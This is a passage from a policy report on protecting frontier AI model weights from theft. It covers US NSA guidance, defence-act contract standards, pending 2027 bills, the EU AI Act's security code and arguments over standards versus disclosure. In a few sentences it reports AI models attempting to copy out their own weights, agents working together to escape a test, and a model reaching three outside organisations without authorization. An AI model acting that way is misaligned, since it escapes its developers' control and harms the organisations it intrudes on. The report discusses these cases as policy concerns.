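| Work with developers | NSA must consult them | NSA may collaborate with them, on a voluntary basis |
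| Deadline | 90 days for a progress report, 270 for the final one | None |
| Publication | A public version | NSA must publish, but may restrict the guidance to chosen readers at a classified level |

The most important omission is the question about government involvement. The NSA may still study whether private companies can keep out a determined state, but it does not have to tell Congress what it finds. The guidance also has no deadline, so it is difficult for Congress to complain that it is late.

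No playbook appears to be public. The NSA now calls its unit the Super Intelligence Security Center. The unit's web page of the same name includes protection against theft in its definition of security but mentions no playbook. It describes a mission centred on the government's own national security systems and the companies that supply the military.

The NSA has published other guidance on AI in the meantime. In March 2026 it released a document on risks in the AI supply chain, including tampered training data and techniques for extracting data from a model, as CADE reported in *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). Congress asked the NSA to look at the supply chain in Section 6601, so the document may partly carry out that instruction. At the end of April, the NSA (2026) joined an Australian agency and others in publishing advice on adopting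 AI agents carefully. That advice mainly helps organisations that use AI, rather than developers trying to protect their weights. The NSA may also have given developers classified guidance.

### Security terms for the Pentagon's suppliers

The same defence act has two sections on AI security at the Defense Department, and Section 1512 is the one that covers the department itself. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses. The policy must address many threats, including model tampering and "model extraction", which includes copying a model by querying it. The department also had to report to Congress on its AI security by August 31, 2026. Section 1512 places no direct requirements on developers.

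*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI systems the department acquires, and then to make suppliers follow them. The framework applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department. This includes cloud companies that only store the weights, which the state laws don't cover.

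The section expressly protects model weights, along with source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms" used to build the system. The framework must cover theft, insider threats, tampering, supply chain risks, system monitoring and incident reporting. The level of security must be proportional to the national security risk if someone stole or tampered with the technology.

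For the most capable systems, Section 1513 sets a protection standard that goes much further than any state law. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". The government uses those systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information.

Meeting that benchmark could be difficult for a commercial model. Agencies usually keep their most sensitive systems on networks separated from the internet, but a model that serves millions of customers has to be reachable from it. A developer could run a separate copy for the military on an isolated network. That would keep the military's questions secret, but a thief could still target the commercial copy, which has the same weights. Since Section 1513 includes the system's weights in the protected technology, the department has a good argument that the requirements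 should apply to every copy. A supplier could answer that the department acquired only the isolated version.

The act also gives suppliers grounds to ask for leniency. The department must tailor its requirements narrowly and weigh the benefits of security against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI. An official could use that provision to reject a measure that slows researchers' work, as many of the most effective measures do. Kraus points out that the department's AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But he finds that cybersecurity is one area where the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree, and that Secretary Pete Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI.

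The requirements would become binding through the department's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* expects the department to also add them to its existing certification scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, a company must show that it meets a set level of security before it can win certain contracts, and at the higher levels outside or government assessors verify this. However, the statute calls for building on CMMC only "to the maximum extent feasible" and allows "other similar action" in place of a DFARS rule.

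If the department takes this route, a careless supplier could face heavier consequences than under the state laws. It could lose the contract, and if it falsely certified its security, it could also be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus penalties.

The department's progress is unclear. Section 1513 sets no date for the framework or for the change to the purchasing rules. It required the department to update the congressional defence committees by mid-June 2026, but not to publish the update. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, from April 2026, describes what the sections instruct the department to do. Section 1513 does not bind any company until the department changes its contracts. Contractors should get some warning, because a significant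 DFARS change normally requires a published draft and a public comment period.

### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

The next defence act has been unusually hard to pass this year, for reasons unconnected with AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version, S. 4784, on June 5, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked it in July in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. House leaders had also arranged to attach a contested voter identification bill before sending the defence bill to the Senate (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

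Congress had still not agreed on a text in mid-October 2026, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version. Congress has to agree on one before January 3, 2027, or start again.

The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text would set up a Defense Department programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A supplier might have to report the theft of its model weights, depending on which incidents the programme covers.

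**The Harrigan amendment.** Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the defence bill to revive much of the playbook and put the Defense Department in charge. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields. The department would have to prepare strategies to protect advanced AI systems' weights, and the "core insights" behind the systems, from nation-states. It would also assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to build such systems.

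The amendment's most radical idea is that the rules for nuclear weapons information might help limit the spread of dangerous AI. The department would review how the Energy Department handles this information, which is legally called Restricted Data. It is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private researcher, and only people with clearance may see it. If Congress applied that rule to frontier weights, a developer could not let an engineer without a clearance work with them, or sell access to the public without an exemption. The amendment calls only for a review from which the department could "potentially" draw, but no other text covered here mentions treating weights as state secrets.

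The amendment's text dates from June 16, 2026. It is unclear whether it became part of the bill the House passed. Members submit far more amendments than the House can debate, so the Rules Committee decides which ones go forward. The House adopts many of these in large bundles with little discussion. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists dozens of amendments in a first bundle that the House adopted by voice vote.

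**The Gillibrand bill.** Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on June 2. The bill would put a reporting clause in the contracts of companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. The department would decide which models count as frontier models, and would have to add the clause to existing contracts within 90 days of enactment.

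The clause would require a supplier to report the theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, or "credible evidence" of an attempt at either, within 72 hours of discovering it. A model's own attempt to copy out weights would count too, and incidents would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. In the March 2028 example, the developer whose weights a foreign service copied would have to report the theft if it supplied the department, and would also have had to report an earlier failed attempt. The duty would cover any model the supplier develops, including unreleased models it has never offered to the military.

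Representative Moran's reporting bill also covers attempted thefts, but only those that had a credible prospect of success. The Gillibrand bill has no such limit. Large developers probably face attempts constantly, and the bill, read literally, could require them to report every phishing email from a state hacking group. The department would have to issue guidance with examples within 90 days, and could use it to exclude trivial cases.

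The bill also contains conflicting deadlines. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw that would have let an outsider copy the weights, but sees no sign that anyone used it. The 72-hour rule covers credible evidence of a "material vulnerability" relating to theft. But the bill sets a separate seven-day deadline for the discovery of a material vulnerability that could permit "extraction" of a model. The guidance could settle which deadline applies.

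The department would pass reports to agencies including the NSA's AI Security Center and US Cyber Command, which could then look for the same attacker at other companies. It would also notify the armed services committees of Congress within a week. The bill sets no minimum level of security and no fines, so a supplier that failed to report would face whatever remedies its contract allowed.

The Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee three days before the committee approved its defence bill. Proposals of this kind usually become law as part of that larger bill, but it is unclear whether any of this one was included. Its other sections may make inclusion harder because they would restrict autonomous weapons and the military's use of AI to analyse Americans' data, which are much more contentious subjects than incident reports.

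The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its own bill, S. 4615, to the full Senate in May. Section 701 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the NSA's centre run a three-year pilot programme to share secret intelligence about threats with AI companies. The centre could warn a developer that a foreign state was inside its network, sabotaging its supply chain or using distillation to copy its model. Most proposals for civilian supervision would have companies report to the government but give them little information in return.

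Only suppliers to the military or the intelligence agencies could join the pilot. The bill also defines a participant as someone who "is a United States citizen", which fits a person better than a company. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the pilot as being for frontier AI developers, so the wording looks like a drafting error that the Senate could easily correct.

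The pilot "shall not establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI. The NSA could therefore tell a developer that a hostile intelligence service was recruiting its engineers, but it could not use the programme to limit how many engineers may copy the weights. Like the playbook bill's clause on regulation, this restriction should make companies more willing to talk to the NSA.

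Section 704 would revive the test-bed from the 2024 Secure AI Act, including testing companies' models before release if the companies agree. The NSA would share what it learned as voluntary guidance. The section directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked, so its drafters seem to have reused older text. Another section would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology, which the bill defines to include American model weights.

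| Text | Status | Who would have to act | What it would do for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3919 | Introduced June 2025 | NSA | Playbook on theft, including the role of government |
| Section 6601, fiscal 2026 act | Enacted December 2025 | NSA | Guidance on theft by states |
| Section 1513, fiscal 2026 act | Enacted December 2025 | Defense Department, then its suppliers | Security standards in contracts |
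| Harrigan amendment | Submitted June 2026; fate unclear | Defense Department | Protection strategies; study of a government project |
| S. 4656 | Referred to committee June 2026 | Suppliers of frontier models | Reports of thefts and attempts within 72 hours |
| S. 4615, Section 701 | Sent to the full Senate May 2026 | NSA | Warnings to suppliers about threats |

### How far guidance and contracts can reach

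In 2025 the Defense Department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A strict security clause in those agreements would have covered most of the leading American developers. It could also have improved security for models the department wasn't buying, because a company that stores all its models on the same computing clusters would find it simpler to secure the clusters than to separate the military's model from the rest.

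But security rules that apply only through contracts can easily lapse, because either side can end a contract. A developer that found the terms too expensive could give up the military's business, which is small beside what the largest companies earn from other customers. The department wants the best models quickly and may not want to lose a supplier over a rule on access to weights. The rules also don't cover companies without such contracts. A start-up that has never sold to the military could train a model as dangerous as a contractor's and let every employee copy it without breaching any federal security requirement.

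Section 1513 also does not cover all of a supplier's models. It applies to systems that the department has acquired, but a developer usually has its newest model for months before anyone can buy it, and it may never sell test versions that lack safeguards. If the developer stores such models on separate servers, it can comply with its contract and still guard them poorly. The Gillibrand bill would at least require a report if somebody stole them.

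Guidance, by contrast, can apply to every developer and every model, but no one has to follow it. It may still be useful, because binding laws need something to refer to. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care would probably look at the NSA's recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary who could copy them into minimum requirements for developers' frameworks.

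California's SB 53 could already make the guidance binding, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the NSA issued guidance on protecting weights and a developer promised in its framework to follow it, California's attorney general could seek a fine if the developer broke that promise. This would work best if the guidance were public, because state officials would struggle to enforce the promise if they lacked the clearance to read the guidance.

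## Would a binding standard protect weights better than disclosure?

A binding standard would probably protect weights better than disclosure against criminals and insiders, as long as somebody checks that developers meet it. It is much less certain that a standard could keep out foreign intelligence services, because no AI company has yet shown that it can stop them. The European Union's AI Act already requires "adequate" security for the most capable models, but regulators could not enforce this requirement until August 2026.

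### The case for a standard

Supporters of a protection standard make four main claims:

- A theft harms people other than the developer, so developers spend too little on preventing it.
- Readers can't check whether a published description of security is true.
- A duty to follow one's own plan rewards modest promises.
- No developer will slow its research for the sake of security unless its competitors do too.

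The claim about spending is ordinary economics. Suppose that a $400 million security programme would cut the chance of a theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. A theft would cost the developer $3 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $20 billion. These figures are invented. The programme is then worth

0.06 × $3 billion = $180 million

to the developer, which won't buy it, and

0.06 × $23 billion = $1.38 billion

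to society as a whole, more than three times its price. A standard would make the developer buy it.

Developers have their own strong reasons to guard their weights. If criminals published a model, anyone could offer it more cheaply than the company that paid to develop it. Anthropic reorganised its engineering staff to improve security in the spring of 2026, although no law set a level of security it had to reach. But a foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, so the developer might lose almost no customers while its country lost a great deal. One would therefore expect companies to defend themselves fairly well against criminals and poorly against states, and the ratings reported in December 2026 are roughly consistent with this.

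The ratings don't prove that developers spend too little, because they would look the same if stopping a state from stealing weights were too hard at any reasonable price. RAND thought in 2024 that money was at least part of the problem. It judged that sufficient security would take large investments, starting immediately, if AI systems rapidly became more capable.

There is better evidence that readers can't check what developers disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quoted the state's expert report, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding. California's investigation of OpenAI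 has since supported ARI's argument.

However, this is an argument for audits more than for standards. A developer could claim to meet a government standard as easily as it could claim to follow its own plan, and someone would still have to inspect the server to check. LawAI, a research group on AI law, treats disclosure and outside assessment as separate tools in its commentary on the June draft of the Great American AI Act. A legislature could require either without the other, and Illinois added audits to a law that sets no minimum standard.

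ARI pointed out that SB 53 would let a large company announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. No leading developer is known to have done so, though OpenAI worded some of its promises loosely.

Developers probably have little incentive to promise less in their frameworks at present, because the fine for breaking them is small. If California raised it from $1 million to $100 million and changed nothing else, lawyers would remove every commitment the company wasn't sure it could meet. Heavier fines would therefore lead to frameworks that promise less, unless the law also set a minimum for what they must contain.

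A security measure that slows research by 10 percent sets a company back about five weeks a year. A company that adopts it alone falls that far behind each rival, but if every leading developer adopts it, none falls behind the others. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity during development, as one would expect from a company willing to accept a burden that its rivals would share.

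But Anthropic's reorganisation shows that companies will take some costly measures alone. An American standard also wouldn't slow foreign developers, and companies might stay just below its thresholds to avoid it. Brookings reports that some critics already worry about this with SB 53, even though its duties are light. Companies would have more reason to avoid a standard that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to meet.

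### The case for disclosure

Defenders of disclosure can reply that nobody yet knows what a good standard would contain, and that a bad one could last for decades. An essay in Lawfare warned that premature regulation "risks permanently placing the U.S. on the wrong path". The essay criticized state AI laws in general, but security rules do go out of date. A standard written in 2023 would have covered hackers and dishonest employees, but probably not hundreds of the company's own AI agents working together to get out of a test.

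Some precautions become outdated much more slowly than others. Encrypting files, limiting access and requiring a second person's approval were good practice long before language models existed, and still are. ARI argued that disclosure laws also become outdated. Such a law has to list the companies it covers, the subjects they must write about and the incidents they must report, and SB 53 provides for regular reviews of its definitions. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise the list, but Congress may take years to change a law even when its members agree that it needs changing. ARI therefore wanted any federal law to let an agency update the details.

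Regulators may also lack the expertise to write a good standard. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models for the European Union had 36 staff just before its powers took effect. ARI answered that an agency could start from the best practices that emerge from the companies' own commitments. Disclosure would then be the first stage of a standard. Similarly, the British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) with the aim of turning it into a baseline standard at ETSI, a European standards organisation.

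Another danger is that a company does only what the checklist requires. Its engineers may spend time collecting evidence for inspectors when they should be looking for intruders, and it may not fund precautions that aren't on the list. Companies also fear delay. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that OpenAI warned legislators SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is California's environmental review law, which opponents of new housing have often used to hold up construction in court.

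OpenAI said this about a disclosure bill, so it would presumably object more strongly to a standard. But much of the delay under CEQA occurs because private citizens can sue. LawAI noted that SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the two bills with a "reasonable" standard, both ruled out private lawsuits and capped penalties. It added that every such choice involves a trade-off, and that critics of a law should be able to describe a better one and have reason to think Congress will pass it. Supporters of disclosure can use the same test, since California has a disclosure law in force and no American legislature has enacted a standard for private developers in general.

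One argument for disclosure is that it can produce a standard without a regulator. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, explains that published safety policies create a public record, which judges and juries can use to decide what counts as reasonable care. If five developers publish policies requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights, a sixth that let one engineer copy them alone will have trouble defending itself after a theft. Brookings adds that companies are unlikely to follow different safety practices in different states, so a promise made for California tends to apply everywhere.

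Comparing developers with their peers works only for precautions that companies describe clearly, and companies may redact the useful parts or describe them vaguely. Peer comparison can also keep security weak. If every leading developer can keep out criminals but none can keep out a nation-state, each looks careful compared with the others.

ARI's remaining objection was that SB 53 doesn't provide for an emergency response. A company that identifies a serious risk doesn't have to reduce it. For weights, this means a developer that found a foreign intelligence service in its network would have no duty under SB 53 to remove it, unless its framework promised to. ARI suggested the RAISE Act as a better model, but that was before New York removed the act's "reasonable" standard. The FRONTIER Act would provide much of what ARI asked for.

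### An honest but weak plan

Suppose that a large developer publishes a framework containing this passage, also invented:

> Our defences should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. We do not expect them to stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

Every word is true, and the company does everything the framework promises. Whether it complies with the law depends on the type of duty.

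| Duty | Does the developer comply? | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Yes | The attorney general and then a court, if someone suspects a false statement |
| Own-plan duty | Yes | The attorney general and then a court, if someone suspects a broken promise |
| Reasonable care | Probably, unless it skipped an affordable precaution | A court, usually after a theft |
| Agency minimum aimed at criminals and insiders | Yes | The agency, before any theft |
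| Agency minimum aimed at states | No, from the day the rule applies | The agency, before any theft |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful, if the model is likely to attract states | The EU's AI Office, before or after a theft |

The passage gives customers and officials the frank warning that a disclosure duty is meant to produce. A duty to follow one's own plan goes further, but in this case it protects the company. Because the company did not promise to keep out states, it complies even if a foreign intelligence service copies the model the following week. If it had made that promise, it would have broken the law by failing to take the measures it described.

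Under a reasonable care standard, the developer would point out that its rivals are no better protected, which is good evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though most tugs carried none. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

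A court would therefore look for a precaution that would have stopped the thief. The developer should win if only an isolated network would have worked and building one would have set research back a year, but it should lose if the thief needed only one stolen password. The developer's frankness might even count against it, because the passage proves that it foresaw an attack by a state. A company that expects to face this standard has a reason to publish something vaguer, so a legislature that requires both disclosure and reasonable care should expect less informative disclosures.

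A minimum standard set by an agency avoids the argument about hindsight, but the agency must decide which attackers developers must defend against. If the standard covers only criminals and insiders, the developer already complies. If it also covers nation-states, the developer must improve its security or stop training such models. This decision affects how well weights are protected more than whether the standard is in a statute or a regulation.

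### Europe's "adequate" security

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers of these models must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act doesn't define "adequate", so Article 55 is a protection standard about as vague as reasonable care, except that a regulator can apply it before anything has gone wrong.

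Most of the detail is in a voluntary document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how companies can demonstrate compliance. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors", and take account of what the company's models can do now and are expected to do.

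The attackers that the Code names explicitly are about the same as those in RAND's SL3. States are not on the list, but a leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them. It is therefore doubtful that the honest but weak plan would be enough in Europe. The plan names the attackers it is meant to stop, as the Code requires, and for a less capable model that list might be complete. But if a model can find new vulnerabilities in critical systems, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, could reasonably say that a state is an expected attacker.

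Having set its goal, a signatory must take appropriate measures to meet it, including those in an appendix. The main ones are these:

| Purpose | Listed measures |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of copies | A secure register of every device and location that stores weights |
| Preventing copying | Access controls on those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage |
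| Protecting stored weights | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, and keys held on a dedicated chip |
| Protecting weights in use | Hardware that shields data even while a chip is processing it, "as appropriate" |
| Limiting access | Multi-factor authentication for authorized people and software only, a check of permissions at least every six months, and limits on how fast data can leave |
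| Guarding buildings | Access for required staff only, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| Stopping insiders, including models | Background checks, training, sandboxes, and checks of training data for tampering |
| Testing the defences | Frequent mock attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, integrity tests for staff, and constant monitoring for intruders |

The imaginary developer whose 2,000 employees share access by password would fail several of these. But the Code requires companies to limit how many people have the most direct access without setting a maximum, so a token cut might technically count. Companies need an outside security review only if their own expertise is inadequate.

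A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the substitute to the AI Office. Before launching a model, it must also send the office a report explaining its Security Goal, its measures, and how closely they match guidance such as RAND's. The office also gets the company's unredacted safety framework. OpenAI's public framework doesn't name the attackers it is designed to stop, but European officials should know who they are if the company follows the Code.

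CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter "a minimum standard of practice". That is accurate for the listed measures, but part of the Code resembles an own-plan duty, because each company writes its own Security Goal. Unlike under SB 53, officials see the goal and can reject it as inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance with the act.

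### Who has signed, and what Brussels has done

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer appears on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that their security is adequate.

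The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The leading developers' signatures show that they can accept a detailed list of security measures when their main rivals accept it too, but they might not have volunteered without a law behind the Code.

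The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a developer's model. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) explains that those businesses can complain about weak cybersecurity, as well as copyright or missing documents.

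The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the main issue was how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing the model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name the companies. A company that fails to answer gets another request and can then face a fine.

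The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when a spokesman told journalists that developers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. A recall would do little about a stolen copy, but the threat of a recall gives developers a reason to fix weak security beforehand.

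In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. That supports the claim that outsiders can't learn enough from published descriptions, even if they have expert staff.

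Lawyers dispute whether the act covers such cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the rules cover a model that escapes from a test. The act may also not cover security at a developer's laboratory, because its duties apply to models on the European market and the most dangerous versions may never be released there. The Code covers a model's "entire model lifecycle", including its development, but it can't extend the act's scope. A company that kept a frontier model entirely in-house could argue that the EU has no authority over how it guards the weights.

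No order or fine over model security appears to be public so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in late November to back full enforcement. It is therefore too early to judge the European rule, but one early sign is discouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a Code that requires them to defend against criminals and insiders, yet the assessments reported in December 2026 put them at or below the level needed for that defense. If those ratings are right, a written standard and more than a year's notice were not enough. However, the ratings are second-hand, and RAND's levels don't correspond exactly to the Code's goal.

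### Results or a list of measures

A legislature that wanted a standard would have to decide whether to require a result or a list of measures. A rule that requires a result, such as keeping criminals from copying the weights, lets engineers choose the method and doesn't go out of date when technology changes. But nobody can see compliance directly, because a company with no known theft may be secure, lucky, or unaware that its weights were stolen.

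A list is much easier to inspect. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether the register of copies exists and when someone last reviewed the permissions. But lists encourage companies to do only what is on them, and some entries become outdated. The EU Code names a protocol for authenticating devices on a network, and a better one may replace it.

The Code makes a sensible compromise. It states the purpose of each measure, gives a default way to achieve it, and accepts a substitute if the company can justify it. A small company that doesn't want to design its own security can follow the defaults. The drawback is that officials must be able to judge the substitutes, which the largest companies are most likely to propose. A staff of 36 could soon receive more justifications than it can read.

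Mock attacks are the most direct way to check whether a developer's security works. American regulators require nuclear power plants to defend against one at least every three years, with a trained team playing the attackers. A regulator could similarly hire a team to try to copy a dummy file the size of a model's weights. If the team succeeds, the developer fails the test, even if its paperwork is complete. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the weights are secure, because a foreign intelligence service has more time and people and is free to break the law.

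### Cost and delay at the highest levels

The highest levels of security are hard to put into law because nobody knows what they would cost, and there are few public estimates. If a law had required SL5 in 2024, when RAND thought no developer could reach it, it would in effect have banned training frontier models.

The largest cost may be time. Suppose that the leading American developer is six months ahead of its closest foreign rival, and that a theft of its weights would wipe out the whole lead. These figures are invented as well. A security measure that slows research by 10 percent for a year costs 1.2 months of the lead. Preventing theft preserves up to six months, so the measure pays for itself only if it reduces the year's chance of theft by more than

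1.2 ÷ 6 = 20 percentage points.

A measure that slows research by 1 percent needs to reduce the chance of theft by only 2 percentage points. This calculation counts only the lead. Measures that slow research more would be justified if it also included the harm a thief might do with the model, or if the lead were larger, since the thief would gain more. Still, the calculation suggests that a standard should start with the many precautions that hardly slow anyone down, such as keeping a register of copies, and require the disruptive ones only for models that states are likely to try to steal.

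The EU Code allows companies to increase their security in stages like this as their models become more capable. But a developer may not know how capable a model is until training is well under way, when there are already weights to steal, and an isolated data centre can take years to plan and build. The Code partly addresses this by making companies estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. A regulator could require them to start building the security for that level by a fixed time before the estimated date. This would give developers a reason to predict slow progress, so someone else should check their forecasts.

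At the top level, a standard would also need to come with government help, such as security clearances for staff. It would be unfair to punish a company for failing to stop an intelligence service if the government had refused it that help.

### How much of the standard should be secret?

Thieves can also read a detailed public standard. If the law requires an alarm when more than a certain amount of data leaves a server each day, a careful thief will take slightly less than that. This is a reason to keep some numbers out of the published text. It is a weaker reason to hide the general measures, because security engineers have long tried to build systems that stay safe even when an attacker knows everything about them except the keys. The EU has published its full list of measures, including where companies should keep their encryption keys.

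Secret rules also have serious drawbacks. Companies can't lobby against a bad rule they haven't seen, academics can't find its mistakes, and a start-up whose staff have no clearances can't read the rule it must follow. Courts would struggle to punish anyone for breaking it.

The rules for American nuclear power plants publicly describe the kind of attacker that guards must be able to defeat, such as a well-trained group with inside help. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are in documents restricted to people with a need to know. A standard for weights could likewise publish the kinds of attacker it covers and the general measures it requires, and put alarm thresholds and warnings about particular groups in a restricted supplement. The public would then at least know whether the government expects developers to resist attacks by states.

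### Weights meant for release

Developers who intend to publish a model's weights still have reason to secure them until then. A company may find during final testing that its model is too dangerous to release, and by then a thief could already have a copy. It may also have versions that it never meant to publish. The EU Code therefore applies until the weights are publicly available or the company has securely deleted them.

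The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The advantage of this exemption is that fewer models need protection as open ones improve, without officials having to revise a computing threshold.

The Code's exemption for models inferior to one whose weights are already public has two weak points. First, a model can be inferior in general and still be better at one dangerous task, such as designing a virus, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare models in such cases. A careful legislature would require a separate comparison for each kind of catastrophic risk. Second, if one developer published the weights of a very powerful model, the Code would no longer require any company with slightly weaker models to secure those models.

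A costly standard might push a developer towards publishing its weights, since that is a lawful way to end the duty to protect them. The largest companies seem unlikely to do this, because they would be giving away the product they sell, but a start-up that couldn't afford the required security might consider it. A security standard can't prevent that, because it governs theft. The legislature would have to decide in a separate rule whether a developer should be free to publish a dangerous model.

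## Why does model security draw support from both parties?

Some politicians want to protect AI models from theft to keep American technology from China, while others want to keep dangerous models away from anyone who might misuse them. Both groups include Republicans and Democrats. They agree most readily on measures that require nothing of AI companies, such as having the NSA write security guidance. Members of both parties have also sponsored security requirements for companies, but Congress has so far ordered them only for the Defense Department's suppliers.

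### The national security argument

The case for model security starts from the claim that advanced AI is a national asset as well as a product. When four House members introduced H.R. 3919, the NSA playbook bill, Republican John Moolenaar called AI "a strategic asset vital to America's economic and national security", according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025). Moolenaar chairs the House select committee on competition with China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said the race to develop and safeguard AI would shape the balance of global power for decades.

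In Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*, Darin LaHood, the bill's lead sponsor, argued that China plans to replace the United States and steals data to do it. He described the American advantage in AI as "a short lead". Theft is more serious when a lead is short, because a single stolen model could wipe it out.

In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China has some of the world's best AI engineers but can't make frontier AI chips at the scale it needs. American export controls keep it from buying the most advanced chips. The committee argued that Chinese companies therefore buy what they lawfully can and turn to smuggling, fraud and theft for the rest.

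Former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American counterintelligence has not kept up. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, made similar points, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The White House has told the national security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme like the one for quantum technology.

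Export controls are meant to leave Chinese developers with too little computing power to train the best models, but stolen weights would let them skip the training. They would still need chips to run the model. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cited an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

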